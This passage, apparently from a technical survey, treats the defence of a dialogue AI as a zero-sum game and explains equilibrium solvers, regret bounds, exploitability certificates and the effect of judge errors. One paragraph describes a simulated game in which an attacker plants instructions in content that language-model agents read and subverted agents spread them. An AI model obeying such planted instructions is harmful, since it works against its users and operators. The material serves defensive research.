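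defender's regret = Σ L(x_t, y_t) − min over x of Σ L(x, y_t)

attacker's regret = max over y of Σ L(x_t, y) − Σ L(x_t, y_t)

When we add the two players' regrets, the losses that actually occurred cancel because the game is zero-sum. Since L is bilinear, the sum of L(x, y_t) over the T rounds is T times L(x, ȳ), where ȳ is the average of the attacker's weights. Likewise, the sum of L(x_t, y) is T times L(x̄, y), where x̄ is the average of the defender's weights. The saddle-point gap of x̄ and ȳ therefore equals the sum of the two regrets divided by T, and it goes to zero whenever both regrets grow more slowly than T.

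Plain mirror descent with a well-chosen step size has regret of order √T, so its gap is of order 1/√T. It can do better by predicting the next gradient. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, state the regret bound for predictive mirror descent in roughly this form:

regret ≤ B/η + η Σ ‖g_t − m_t‖² − (1/8η) Σ ‖x_(t+1) − x_t‖².

Here g_t is the actual gradient, m_t is the prediction, and B depends on the range of d. Optimistic mirror descent uses the previous gradient as its prediction:

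```
choose a step size η
start x, y and the base points u, w at uniform play
g ← A y;  h ← Aᵀ x                      # first predictions
repeat T times:
    x ← the x that minimises  η⟨g, x⟩ + D(x, u)
    y ← the y that maximises  η⟨h, y⟩ − D(y, w)
    g ← A y;  h ← Aᵀ x                  # actual gradients
    u ← the u′ that minimises  η⟨g, u′⟩ + D(u′, u)
    w ← the w′ that maximises  η⟨h, w′⟩ − D(w′, w)
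return the averages of x and y over the T rounds
```

The defender's prediction error is A(y_t − y_(t−1)), which is small if the attacker has changed its strategy only a little. The attacker's regret bound contains a negative term that grows with that change. If η is at most 1/(√8·‖A‖), the negative terms cancel the errors, and the sum of the regrets stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. Dividing by T gives a gap of order 1/T. Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror prox has the same rate but needs twice as many gradients, because it recomputes the predictions at the start of each round, as g ← A w and h ← Aᵀ u.

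This cancellation requires both players to run the algorithm. No algorithm can keep its regret constant against an opponent who can do anything. Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, prove that on every treeplex, some sequence of rewards forces any learner to incur expected regret of at least order √(T log |V|), where |V| is the number of merged plans. In their construction, the rewards at the leaves are random and average zero, so the learner's expected gain is zero, while the plan that turns out best in hindsight benefits from luck. The proof is difficult because plans share moves, so their rewards are correlated.

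Mirror descent with the dilated entropy matches this lower bound up to a constant when every β(j) is 1. The two-turn dialogue has 4,096 merged plans, so log |V| is 8.3. Adding a third turn raises log |V| to 27, which increases the unavoidable regret by a factor of only about 1.8, even though the number of plans grows far more. The theorem applies once T exceeds a constant times log^14(|V| + 1). Even if that constant is 1, this is about 8 trillion rounds for the two-turn dialogue, so the theorem describes long-run growth rather than a practical limit. It also doesn't rule out the 1/T rate in self-play, because there the opponent isn't choosing rewards to defeat the learner.

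### The excessive gap technique

Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique achieves a gap of order 1/T in a different way. The saddle-point gap is f(x) − φ(y), where f(x) = max over y of L(x, y) and φ(y) = min over x of L(x, y). Both functions have kinks where the best response changes, and these kinks slow gradient methods. In the one-review game, f is the larger of 1 − p and 2p, and its kink is at the solution, p = 1/3.

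The technique smooths both functions with distance-generating functions, shifted so that their minimum is zero:

f_μ(x) = max over y of [L(x, y) − μ_y d(y)]

φ_μ(y) = min over x of [L(x, y) + μ_x d(x)]

With the dilated entropy, one backward pass computes either smoothed function. Smoothing lowers f and raises φ. Without smoothing, f(x) is never below φ(y), but with enough smoothing the order reverses and f_μ(x) ≤ φ_μ(y), which is the excessive gap condition. Smoothing changes f by at most μ_y times the range of d on the attacker's treeplex, and φ by at most μ_x times the range of d on the defender's. So as long as the condition holds, the true gap f(x) − φ(y) is at most the sum of these two amounts.

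The algorithm starts with enough smoothing to satisfy the condition. Each iteration reduces μ_x or μ_y and mixes a smoothed best response into the current strategies so that the condition still holds. After T iterations, both smoothing parameters and the gap are of order 1/T.

With the dilated entropy, Kroer and colleagues give the rate as L·M²·2^d·log n / T, where L is the largest payoff entry, d is the largest number of successive decisions a player makes, n is the largest number of moves at an information set, and M is the largest possible sum of a strategy's weights. M matters most for dialogues. In the two-turn example, a deterministic defender puts weight 1 on one response to each of three first prompts and nine later prompts, so M is 12. A third turn raises M to 39 and M²·2^d from 576 to 12,168. Each further turn multiplies the bound by about 20.

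### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate learner at each information set, and each learner minimises its own regret. In its standard form, CFR needs no distance function or step size.

The learner values a move by its expected payoff, assuming the player has steered towards this information set. The calculation includes the probabilities of the opponent's moves, chance events and the player's own later moves, but leaves out those of the player's own earlier moves. The defender's losses at turn 2 against the coin-tossing attacker are 1/2 for reviewing and 3/2 for not reviewing, however rarely the defender lets message 1 pass. The loss for letting message 1 pass is then the average of these two, weighted by the defender's current turn-2 probabilities. CFR therefore also works backwards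 from the last turn, but it uses this weighted average where the dilated entropy uses a soft minimum.

The learner usually follows a rule called regret matching. A move's regret in one round is how much better it would have done than the learner's actual mixture. The learner adds up each move's regrets over the rounds and plays the moves with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, it can play uniformly.

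We can run this by hand on the one-review game without its dominated moves, so that the defender always uses its review and the attacker always strikes. Both players update simultaneously:

| Step | Review at 1, strike at 1 | Defender's total regrets (review 1, save) | Attacker's total regrets (strike at 1, wait) | Running averages | Gap of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/4, 1/4 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
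| 2 | 0, 0 | −9/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0, 3/4 | −2, 1/4 | 1, −1/2 | 1/6, 5/12 | 5/12 |

At step 1, both players choose by coin toss, and each could gain 1/4 by deviating, the defender by saving the review and the attacker by waiting. Both do so at step 2, so the defender reviews the attacker's late strike and the attacker gets nothing. Striking early would have gained it 1. The attacker's total regrets become 3/4 for striking early and 1/4 for waiting, so at step 3 it strikes early with probability 3/4. After step 3, the largest total regrets are 1/4 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. Their sum divided by the three steps is 5/12, the gap in the last column.

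Minimising regret separately at each information set works for the whole game because a player's overall regret is at most the sum of its local regrets (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Games*). With regret matching, the local regret at an information set with N moves is at most L√(NT), where L is the largest payoff. The gap is therefore of order 1/√T. The bound is loose, though. The defender in the two-turn dialogue has 21 information sets with two moves each, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound on its average regret is 21√2/√T. Getting this below 0.01 would take almost nine million rounds.

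### Why the variants of CFR are faster than their bounds

The run above also shows a weakness of regret matching. The defender's regret for reviewing message 1 drops to −9/4 at step 2 and recovers slowly. The attacker strikes at turn 1 with certainty from step 4 on, but the defender doesn't review message 1 again until step 7.

Regret matching⁺, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after each round. With this change, the defender in the same game reviews message 1 with probability 8/13 at step 4. CFR⁺ uses this rule, updates the players alternately instead of simultaneously, and gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. Discounted CFR instead gives old regrets less weight as the run continues. Predictive CFR⁺ adds a forecast of the next regrets before choosing a strategy, much as optimistic mirror descent does with gradients.

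Farina and colleagues tested their predictive version on 18 benchmark games. It converged much faster than CFR⁺ and the discounted variants in every game except two poker games, sometimes by two or more orders of magnitude. Discounted CFR was fastest on poker, except in shallow games. They conclude that researchers should test on other games besides poker, because the ranking of older algorithms also changed in those games. This matters for dialogue, which has no established benchmark in this literature.

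CFR⁺ has a proven bound of order 1/√T, the same as CFR, but it has often outperformed methods with a rate of 1/T. Waugh and Bagnell suggest that this is because the bound allows for an opponent who changes strategy abruptly. Two learners who both adjust gradually make the problem smoother for each other, and gradient methods can take larger steps on smooth problems. As evidence, they point to a variant of CFR that plays against exact best responses, which do change abruptly. Its convergence is more erratic and closer to the bound.

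Farina and colleagues also show that regret matching and regret matching⁺ are closely related to standard gradient methods. Regret matching⁺ is mirror descent on a different problem, in which a player chooses a vector of non-negative numbers and then rescales it into probabilities. The step size doesn't need tuning because it only changes the length of the vector, and rescaling removes its effect.

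### A comparison on large poker endgames

Before 2018, researchers had compared the excessive gap technique with CFR only on small and medium-sized games. Kroer and colleagues compared them on two last-round endgames that had been faced by Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. The larger endgame has about 140,000 sequences per player and 176 million leaves. The smaller has 43,000 sequences for one player, 86,000 for the other, and 54 million leaves.

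The experiment compared five algorithms on one graphics processor: CFR with regret matching, CFR with regret matching⁺, CFR⁺, and two versions of the excessive gap technique. Both versions used hand-tuned initial smoothing. The more aggressive one also reduced the smoothing as fast as the excessive gap condition allowed, backing off whenever a step violated that condition. The target was a sum of regrets of one thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet), or 10 cents when the big blind is $100.

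CFR⁺ and the aggressive excessive gap version both reached the target after about 400 iterations in each endgame. The other three algorithms needed about 3,000 in the smaller endgame, and the less aggressive excessive gap version was the slowest in the larger one. But CFR⁺ computes two gradients per iteration, while the aggressive version computes four because it has to check the condition. In total, CFR⁺ needed about 800 gradients and the aggressive version about 1,800, which is slightly more than the factor of two given in the paper.

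The experiment shows that a method with a 1/T guarantee can compete on a real game, but CFR⁺ still performed better. CFR⁺ began to slow down towards the end of the run on the smaller endgame, and Kroer and colleagues recommend the excessive gap technique when high precision or a guarantee against such slowdowns matters. They had put little effort into tuning that technique. The experiment also covered only two endgames of the same card game, and the point where one method overtakes the other could be different in a game structured like a dialogue.

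### Average and last iterates

CFR's guarantee applies to the average of the strategies played so far. The last iterate, the strategy of the current round, can be much worse. At steps 4 to 6 of the run on the one-review game, the defender always saves its review and the attacker always strikes at turn 1. That pair of strategies has a gap of 1, while the averages after step 6 have a gap of 1/3. The averages don't improve at every step, since their gap was 1/4 after step 5. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) cites a game with three moves per player in which the last iterates of regret matching⁺ and its predictive variant never converge.

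Averaging strategies stored as tables requires only a second table. Averaging is harder when the strategy is a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average the strategies they produce. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) recall in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, averaging sequence-form weights is the same as drawing one strategy at random before play. A developer could therefore store every version of the network and draw one for each conversation. The alternative is to train another network to imitate the average, but Meng and colleagues point out that this introduces further errors.

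A method whose last iterate converges avoids both. Meng and colleagues achieve this convergence by solving a series of modified games, each with a penalty on the strategies and a minimum probability for every move. They prove that the last iterate of CFR⁺ converges in each modified game, and the solutions of these games approach an equilibrium of the original game. In nine test games, including small poker games and Battleship, their algorithm clearly outperformed earlier ones with last-iterate guarantees.

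Li and Huang instead analyse an unmodified algorithm, a form of predictive regret matching⁺ that divides each player's vector of total regrets by its length, so that the length acts as an automatic step size. They prove that in every zero-sum matrix game the length settles at a finite limit and the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium. Near a unique equilibrium, if the limiting step size is small enough, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is much faster than 1/T. They tested 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184, all of which met the step-size condition.

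These proofs cover matrix games, not treeplexes. For treeplexes, Li and Huang report only experiments on two small poker games, where the growth of the regret vector tracked the gap closely enough to replace most best-response calculations. The convergence rate also depends on the game. This is unavoidable for algorithms that keep all their past regrets, because an earlier lower bound rules out a game-independent last-iterate rate for them.

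Li and Huang report that *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) proves constant regret for a related algorithm, which implies a gap of order 1/T for the averages. It also proves a best-iterate rate of 1/√T, meaning that at least one of the first T strategy pairs has a gap of that order. But to use a strategy from that pair, a developer has to find out which round produced it.

### Learning from sampled conversations

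The methods described so far compute exact gradients, which requires a pass over the whole game tree. When the tree is too large for that, a solver can play out individual conversations and learn from the results. In each conversation, the solver sees losses only for the moves that the players made.

The standard correction is importance sampling. If the defender made a sequence of moves that it plays with probability 1/100, the solver multiplies the observed loss by 100 and records zero for the sequences the defender didn't play. The estimate is correct on average but varies enormously from one conversation to the next. This variation grows with the length of the conversation, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If the defender gives ten responses that each had a probability of 1/2, the solver multiplies the loss by 1,024.

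Sampling also slows last-iterate convergence. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) studies players who see only their own move and the resulting loss. The average strategies can reach a gap of order t^(−1/2) after t plays, but a lower bound from 2025 shows that no algorithm can guarantee the last iterate a rate better than t^(−1/4) if the players don't tell each other their moves. The algorithm in the 2026 paper achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors, and its guarantee extends to extensive-form games with perfect recall. The algorithm's distance-generating function is minus the sum of the logarithms of the weights, which grows without limit as any weight approaches zero. This keeps the importance-sampling corrections under control.

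Halving the gap takes 16 times as many plays at a rate of t^(−1/4), four times as many at t^(−1/2), and twice as many at 1/t. Fiegel and colleagues also acknowledge that the constants in their bound would be high, although they expect reasonable ones in practice. They acknowledge too that each update changes the strategy throughout the tree, which is impractical for a method that samples because the tree is too large.

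### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods train a neural network on sampled play by raising the probability of moves that turned out well. They are standard in single-agent reinforcement learning, but many researchers considered them unsuitable for games with hidden information, because two such learners can cycle through strategies without converging. Researchers therefore built neural versions of CFR and of algorithms based on best responses. Importance sampling makes the training signal of the most direct neural CFR very noisy, so the network learns poorly.

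Rudolph and colleagues questioned whether this extra machinery is necessary. Their starting point was magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method from 2023. At each information set, its new policy π maximises

expected value of the moves − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t),

where KL is the distance that comes from the entropy of a single decision, π_t is the current policy, and ρ is a reference policy such as uniform play. The last term is the penalty from ordinary mirror descent, and the middle one pulls the policy towards the reference, which damps the cycling. Widely used methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limit the size of each update and reward randomness. Rudolph and colleagues therefore hypothesised that, with proper tuning, they would do as well as the specialised algorithms.

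To test this, they wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets: a dice game and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. With the sequence form, each computation fits on ordinary hardware and takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They compared seven algorithms, trying 50 settings of each on every game and then rerunning the best five with ten new random seeds. This took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

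The three generic policy-gradient methods, including PPO, had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Two of the specialised algorithms matched them in some cases but usually did worse. The neural version of CFR was uncompetitive in all five games, and policy-space response oracles, which builds up a pool of best responses, was uncompetitive in most of them.

Policy-gradient methods have less theoretical support than CFR. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method converges in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games. The proof covers only the best iterate, and the limit is an equilibrium of a game with an added penalty.

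Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist. They published every run because they had expected the specialised algorithms to lose and had done the tuning themselves. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer comparison could produce a different ranking.

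## What does an approximate solution guarantee against the worst attacker?

A first-order method stops with a defender strategy x̄, an attacker strategy ȳ and a saddle-point gap that is small but not zero. If the gap is at most ε, the defender's expected loss is at most the value of the game plus ε, whatever the attacker does within the model. The proof is short. Write v for the value, f(x̄) for the defender strategy's worst-case loss, and φ(ȳ) for the loss that the attacker strategy guarantees. For every attacker strategy y,

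L(x̄, y) ≤ f(x̄) ≤ φ(ȳ) + ε ≤ v + ε.

By definition, f(x̄) is the largest loss any attacker can cause against x̄. No attacker can guarantee a loss above v, so φ(ȳ) ≤ v. The gap f(x̄) − φ(ȳ) is at most ε, so f(x̄) ≤ v + ε.

The proof doesn't require y to be rational. The bound holds for an attacker who types at random, one who wants something other than the defender's loss, and one who has read the defender's probabilities in advance. The proof uses ȳ only to bound the game's value, so ȳ doesn't need to resemble any real attacker.

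After three steps of the CFR run on the one-review game, the average defender reviews message 1 with probability 1/6, and the gap is 5/12. The proof therefore guarantees a loss of at most 2/3 + 5/12 = 13/12. The actual worst-case loss is 5/6, which occurs when the attacker strikes early. The bound is loose because the gap also includes a shortfall of 1/4 from the attacker's average strategy.

### Certifying a strategy after the solver stops

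The gap of the players' average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets. *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) describes this link as a well-known folk theorem. If neither average regret exceeds ε, the gap is at most 2ε. A developer can therefore stop the algorithm at any time and still have an approximate equilibrium.

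A convergence theorem bounds these regrets before the run starts, but the bound is usually far too pessimistic, so it is better to measure the result with a best-response computation. We compute the attacker's gradient Aᵀx̄ and work backwards through the attacker's information sets, keeping the move with the largest loss at each one. In the one-review game with x(R) = 1/6 and x(PR) = 5/6, striking at turn 2 causes a loss of 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 and never striking causes none, so the largest loss after waiting at turn 1 is 1/3. Striking at turn 1 causes a loss of 5/6, so the worst-case loss is 5/6.

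This computation takes a single pass over the tree and works for any strategy, whether it came from a buggy solver, a neural network, or a handwritten rule, as long as we know the defender's probabilities at every information set. It gives f(x̄) directly, which is the number a developer deploying the defence needs. The gap measures how much that number could still fall with further solving.

### When the best response is out of reach

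Computing an exact best response takes a full pass over the game tree, which is too much computation in the largest games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes it as barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and intractable for the no-limit game, which has around 10^160. The paper instead trains an attacker against a fixed defender strategy. Fixing that strategy gives the attacker an ordinary single-agent problem, so it can learn by reinforcement learning and search.

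The loss that a trained attacker causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because L(x̄, y) ≤ f(x̄) for any particular y. Timbers and colleagues measured the gap using simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls in a simplified no-limit game, their learned attacker found 1.61 big blinds per game out of a possible 2.33 (added over both seats), or 69%. Local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb, found 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 8.71 out of 8.80, and local best response found only 5.69. Without the true values, they could not have known how close either attacker came to the worst case.

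A lower bound on exploitability can still show that a strategy is bad. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) applied local best response to strong poker programs, including the second and third best in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, which loses three quarters of a big blind per hand according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). The programs that merged similar cards lost more than three big blinds per hand. These programs had done well against each other, but those results were evidently a poor guide to their worst case.

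Testing against an equilibrium attacker is no substitute for testing against a best response either. In Leduc poker, a small test game, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium strategy from CFR⁺ won 0.72 per game against a policy-gradient agent, while a best response would have won about 2.39, averaged over the two seats. An equilibrium attacker may leave a weak defender's mistakes unexploited. Similarly, when a dialogue defender survives a round of red-teaming (attacks by testers who try to make it fail), the result gives no upper bound on what a better attacker could do.

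We can get an upper bound without searching the entire tree by assigning each unexplored branch the largest loss that could lie below it, then computing the attacker's best response. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) does this for games that exist only as a simulator, provided the simulator supplies correct, though not necessarily tight, bounds on the payoffs below any point in the tree. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the defender's own moves lead to some unexplored branch with probability 1/1,000. That branch can then add at most 0.001 to the worst case, whatever the attacker does.

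Zhang and Sandholm also allow for unknown chance probabilities, which they estimate from play, so their certificate is correct only with high probability. After t games, the certified gap is of order √(log t / t), and they prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting. In their experiments, they obtained useful guarantees after expanding only a small fraction of the tree.

### What the guarantee covers

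The guarantee bounds an expected loss, in one conversation, over the moves and payoffs in the model. Each of these qualifications matters.

Attacks with the same expected loss can have very different outcomes. Against the optimal defence in the one-review game, an early strike has a 2/3 chance of causing a loss of 1, and a late strike has a 1/3 chance of causing a loss of 2, so both have an expected loss of 2/3. If a loss of 2 would be ruinous and a loss of 1 merely annoying, the payoffs have to reflect this before anyone solves the game.

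The restriction to one conversation is more serious, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each conversation fails with probability 1% independently, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Sixty-nine attempts are enough for an even chance.

Whether repeated attempts undermine the guarantee depends on how the harm accumulates. If a thief steals a little each time, the expected total loss over 100 conversations is at most 100(v + ε). This holds even if the attacker learns from earlier attempts, because the bound applies to each new conversation regardless of what came before. But if the attacker needs a dangerous piece of information only once, a bound of 1% per conversation still allows a 63% chance of the full loss over 100 conversations.

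Both calculations assume the defender draws a new plan in every conversation. Suppose instead that the defender in the one-review game draws its plan once, with the optimal probabilities, and then keeps it. An attacker who strikes at turn 1 of the first conversation learns which plan the defender is using. From then on, the attacker gains 2 per conversation if the defender always reviews message 1, and 1 if the defender always saves the review. The defender's expected loss is then (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 1 = 4/3 per conversation, twice the value of the game.

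The game must therefore include retries whenever the attacker can make them. The tree continues after a failed attempt, and the leaves record the harm from the whole campaign. This makes the game larger, but it also gives the defender new moves. For example, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and the defender recognises half of the failed attempts and bans the user. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.495), or about 2%, even with unlimited attempts. If the attacker can open a new account for free, the ban achieves nothing, and the model has to include that move too. More generally, the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a move the model omits, which is a severe restriction when the moves are natural language.

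### When the payoffs are wrong

The remaining qualification concerns the payoffs. In a dialogue game they usually come from a judge, a model or person that scores finished conversations, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the solver works with estimated losses L̂, each within τ of the true loss L. Expected losses are averages, so they are also within τ of the truth. Let (x̂, ŷ) be an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. Then for every attacker strategy y,

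L(x̂, y) ≤ L̂(x̂, y) + τ ≤ L̂(x̂, ŷ) + τ ≤ L(x̂, ŷ) + 2τ.

The first and last steps each swap true and estimated losses, which adds τ to the bound. The middle step holds because ŷ is a best response to x̂ in the estimated game. The attacker therefore gains at most 2τ by deviating in the true game. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the defender, so the pair is a 2τ-Nash equilibrium of the true game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any number of players, without assuming zero-sum payoffs.

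If the game is zero-sum and the estimated game has value v̂, then in the true game the defender's worst-case loss is at most v̂ + τ and the attacker's strategy guarantees at least v̂ − τ. The true saddle-point gap is therefore at most 2τ, and the defender loses at most v + 2τ against any attacker. If the solver stopped early with a gap of ε in the estimated game, the bound becomes v + ε + 2τ. This follows from a result in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that changing the payoffs changes the gap of a fixed pair of strategies by at most twice the largest payoff change.

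The factor of two is unavoidable in general. Suppose the attacker has only one move, and the defender can choose between two replies with true losses of 0 and 0.2. A judge with errors of 0.1 could score both as 0.1. The solver may then choose the second reply, whose loss is 2τ above the value. A tiny change in either score can also switch the solver's choice. Nie and colleagues prove that the strategies a solver returns can jump like this, even though the gap of any fixed pair of strategies changes smoothly with the payoffs.

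In the one-review game, suppose the judge scores late harm as 1 instead of 2. The defender then sets 1 − p equal to p, reviews message 1 with probability 1/2, and reports a worst case of 1/2. A late strike actually causes expected harm of 2 × 1/2 = 1, twice the reported worst case. The optimal defence would have limited the worst case to 2/3. The solver cannot detect this error because its gap in the estimated game is zero.

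If a judge's scores are noisy but right on average, averaging n scores reduces the error roughly in proportion to 1/√n. More data doesn't correct a consistent error, such as always scoring late harm as 1. Where noise is the problem, estimating payoffs in the tree is also better than estimating them in a table of complete plans. The two-turn dialogue has 36 possible conversations, and their scores determine all 4.6 billion entries in its table. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves a tighter bound on the players' regret when analysts estimate payoffs in the tree.

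### Which payoff errors matter

The 2τ bound depends on the least accurate score, even if that score belongs to a conversation neither player would ever bring about. This is a problem when scores are hard to obtain and a developer has to guess some of them. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) replaces it with a bound that weights each error according to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

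Let e(i, j) be the error in the defender's payoff when its policy i meets the attacker's policy j, and let q̂(j) be the probability of policy j in the computed equilibrium. Regret here means how much a player could gain by switching to its best reply against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The defender's regret is then at most

2 × max over i of Σ over j of q̂(j)·|e(i, j)|.

The sum is a weighted average of errors, so it never exceeds τ. An error involving an attacker policy with probability zero doesn't affect the defender's regret. An even tighter bound keeps the signs of the errors, because only errors that make an alternative policy look worse than it is, or the current strategy look better than it is, create regret.

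In the misjudged one-review game, only one of the four table entries is wrong, the one where the defender reviews message 1 and the attacker waits. In the computed equilibrium, each player chooses between its two options with equal probability. The standard bound on the defender's regret is 2. The weighted bound is 1, because the attacker waits only half the time. The signed bound is 1/4, because the error makes the current strategies look better by 1/4 (they reach the wrong entry with probability 1/4) and makes no alternative look worse. This is exactly what the defender could gain by always saving its review.

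These are bounds on regret at equilibrium, not on worst-case loss. In a zero-sum game the difference is small, because the two players' regrets add up to the saddle-point gap. But the games Lanier and colleagues study are general-sum, meaning the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. An attacker may therefore be able to hurt the defender badly with a deviation that gains the attacker nothing. Lanier and colleagues write in their introduction that no attacker can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than the computed exploitability. This is true of the attacker's gain, but not of the defender's loss.

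Regret-weighted payoff sampling is used within policy-space response oracles, which alternates between solving a small game and training a new best response for each player. Each new policy adds a row or column to the payoff table, and each entry takes many simulator runs to measure. The method measures some entries and predicts the rest with a group of small neural networks trained on all earlier measurements. It prioritizes entries that matter at equilibrium and on which the networks disagree. It also measures some entries at random, because the networks can fail to distinguish policies with very different payoffs.

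Lanier and colleagues first tested this on synthetic games with 21 policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. They report exploitability as the larger of the two players' regrets. The budget was 5% of the payoff table at each of 12 rounds, and the results below are averages over 16 runs:

| Method | Simulator runs | Exploitability, game with hidden policy qualities | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
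|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random sampling | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Measuring every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Colonel Blotto is a game about dividing soldiers between battlefields. Its equilibria use about 12 policies per player instead of two, so many more of the table's entries matter, and measuring every entry still worked better than the new method. In the other game, the two approaches did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

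In a separate set of 240 runs, the signed bound, with an allowance for the solver's error, was four to six times tighter than the standard one. The standard bound overestimated the true exploitability by a median factor of 11.4, and the signed bound by 2.3. Computing either bound requires the true payoffs, because the error is the difference between the estimated and true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis that the bounds are diagnostics and not deployable certificates, but in their conclusion they describe the bounds as needing no access to the true payoffs.

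A separate certificate bounds exploitability using only simulated payoffs. It assigns the maximum payoff to every entry that the simulator hasn't measured, finds each player's best deviation under those payoffs, and adds an allowance for noise. It requires measurements for every pair of policies that the equilibrium uses. The bound held in all 48 test runs but was very loose. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged about 0.94 on the games with hidden qualities, which is nearly worthless, and 0.52 on Colonel Blotto, while the average true exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062.

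Most of this looseness comes from having only four simulator runs per entry, which alone contributes 0.48. In the games with two equilibrium policies per player, only 80 of the 441 entries can affect either player's regret. If the simulator measures all 80, the cost of a tighter certificate is as follows:

| Certified exploitability | Runs per entry | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
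| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

Measuring every entry in the table four times takes 1,764 runs, so certifying 0.05 takes about 18 times as many runs as finding the strategy.

Lanier and colleagues also ran tests in two cyber-defence simulators. In CyGym, an attacker takes over computers in a network and a defender tries to stop it. The other, the Agentic Network Security Game, replaces the computers with language-model agents. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and a subverted agent can pass them on to others. The defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate an agent, but its audits are noisy, and the attacker can't see resets. The attacker chooses a target, goal and channel rather than writing a message, so the game still has a finite list of moves.

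The tests began with a mostly complete payoff table. CyGym had six policies per player and 11 entries left to measure, and the agent game had seven policies per player and 13 entries to measure. In both games, the new method needed to measure only one entry to reach the lowest exploitability that any method achieved. Minimum-regret-first search needed most of the remaining entries to match it, as did random sampling with a simpler way of filling in the missing payoffs. When Lanier and colleagues kept the predictions but chose entries at random, the agent game took four measurements instead of one. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the payoffs differed so little between policies that all the methods that measured anything performed about equally well.

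These tests measured exploitability only against the six or seven policies in each pool. An attacker policy outside the pool could do better, and finding the best one is the same intractable best-response problem that Timbers and colleagues could only approximate by training.

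## What is lost when the payoffs are not zero-sum?

In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium defence also has the smallest worst-case loss, and the defender could announce it in advance without losing anything. Both properties depend on the attacker gaining exactly what the defender loses. In practice, reviews delay harmless users, attacks take effort, and a thief wants money rather than damage. Some of these differences barely affect the theory, but others force the defender to choose between an equilibrium defence, the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, and the one that is best to announce.

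### Costs that only one player bears

Suppose reviewing message 1 in the one-review game delays harmless users, and the developer values this delay at 0.3. Reviewing message 2 causes no delay worth counting. The defender's losses are now:

| | Attacker strikes at turn 1 | Attacker strikes at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender reviews message 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Defender saves the review for message 2 | 1 | 0 |

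The attacker still gains only the harm, but the defender also loses 0.3 from the delay whenever it reviews message 1. This extra loss is the same whatever the attacker does. Adding 0.3 to the attacker's gain whenever the defender reviews message 1 therefore makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best responses, so the equilibria stay the same.

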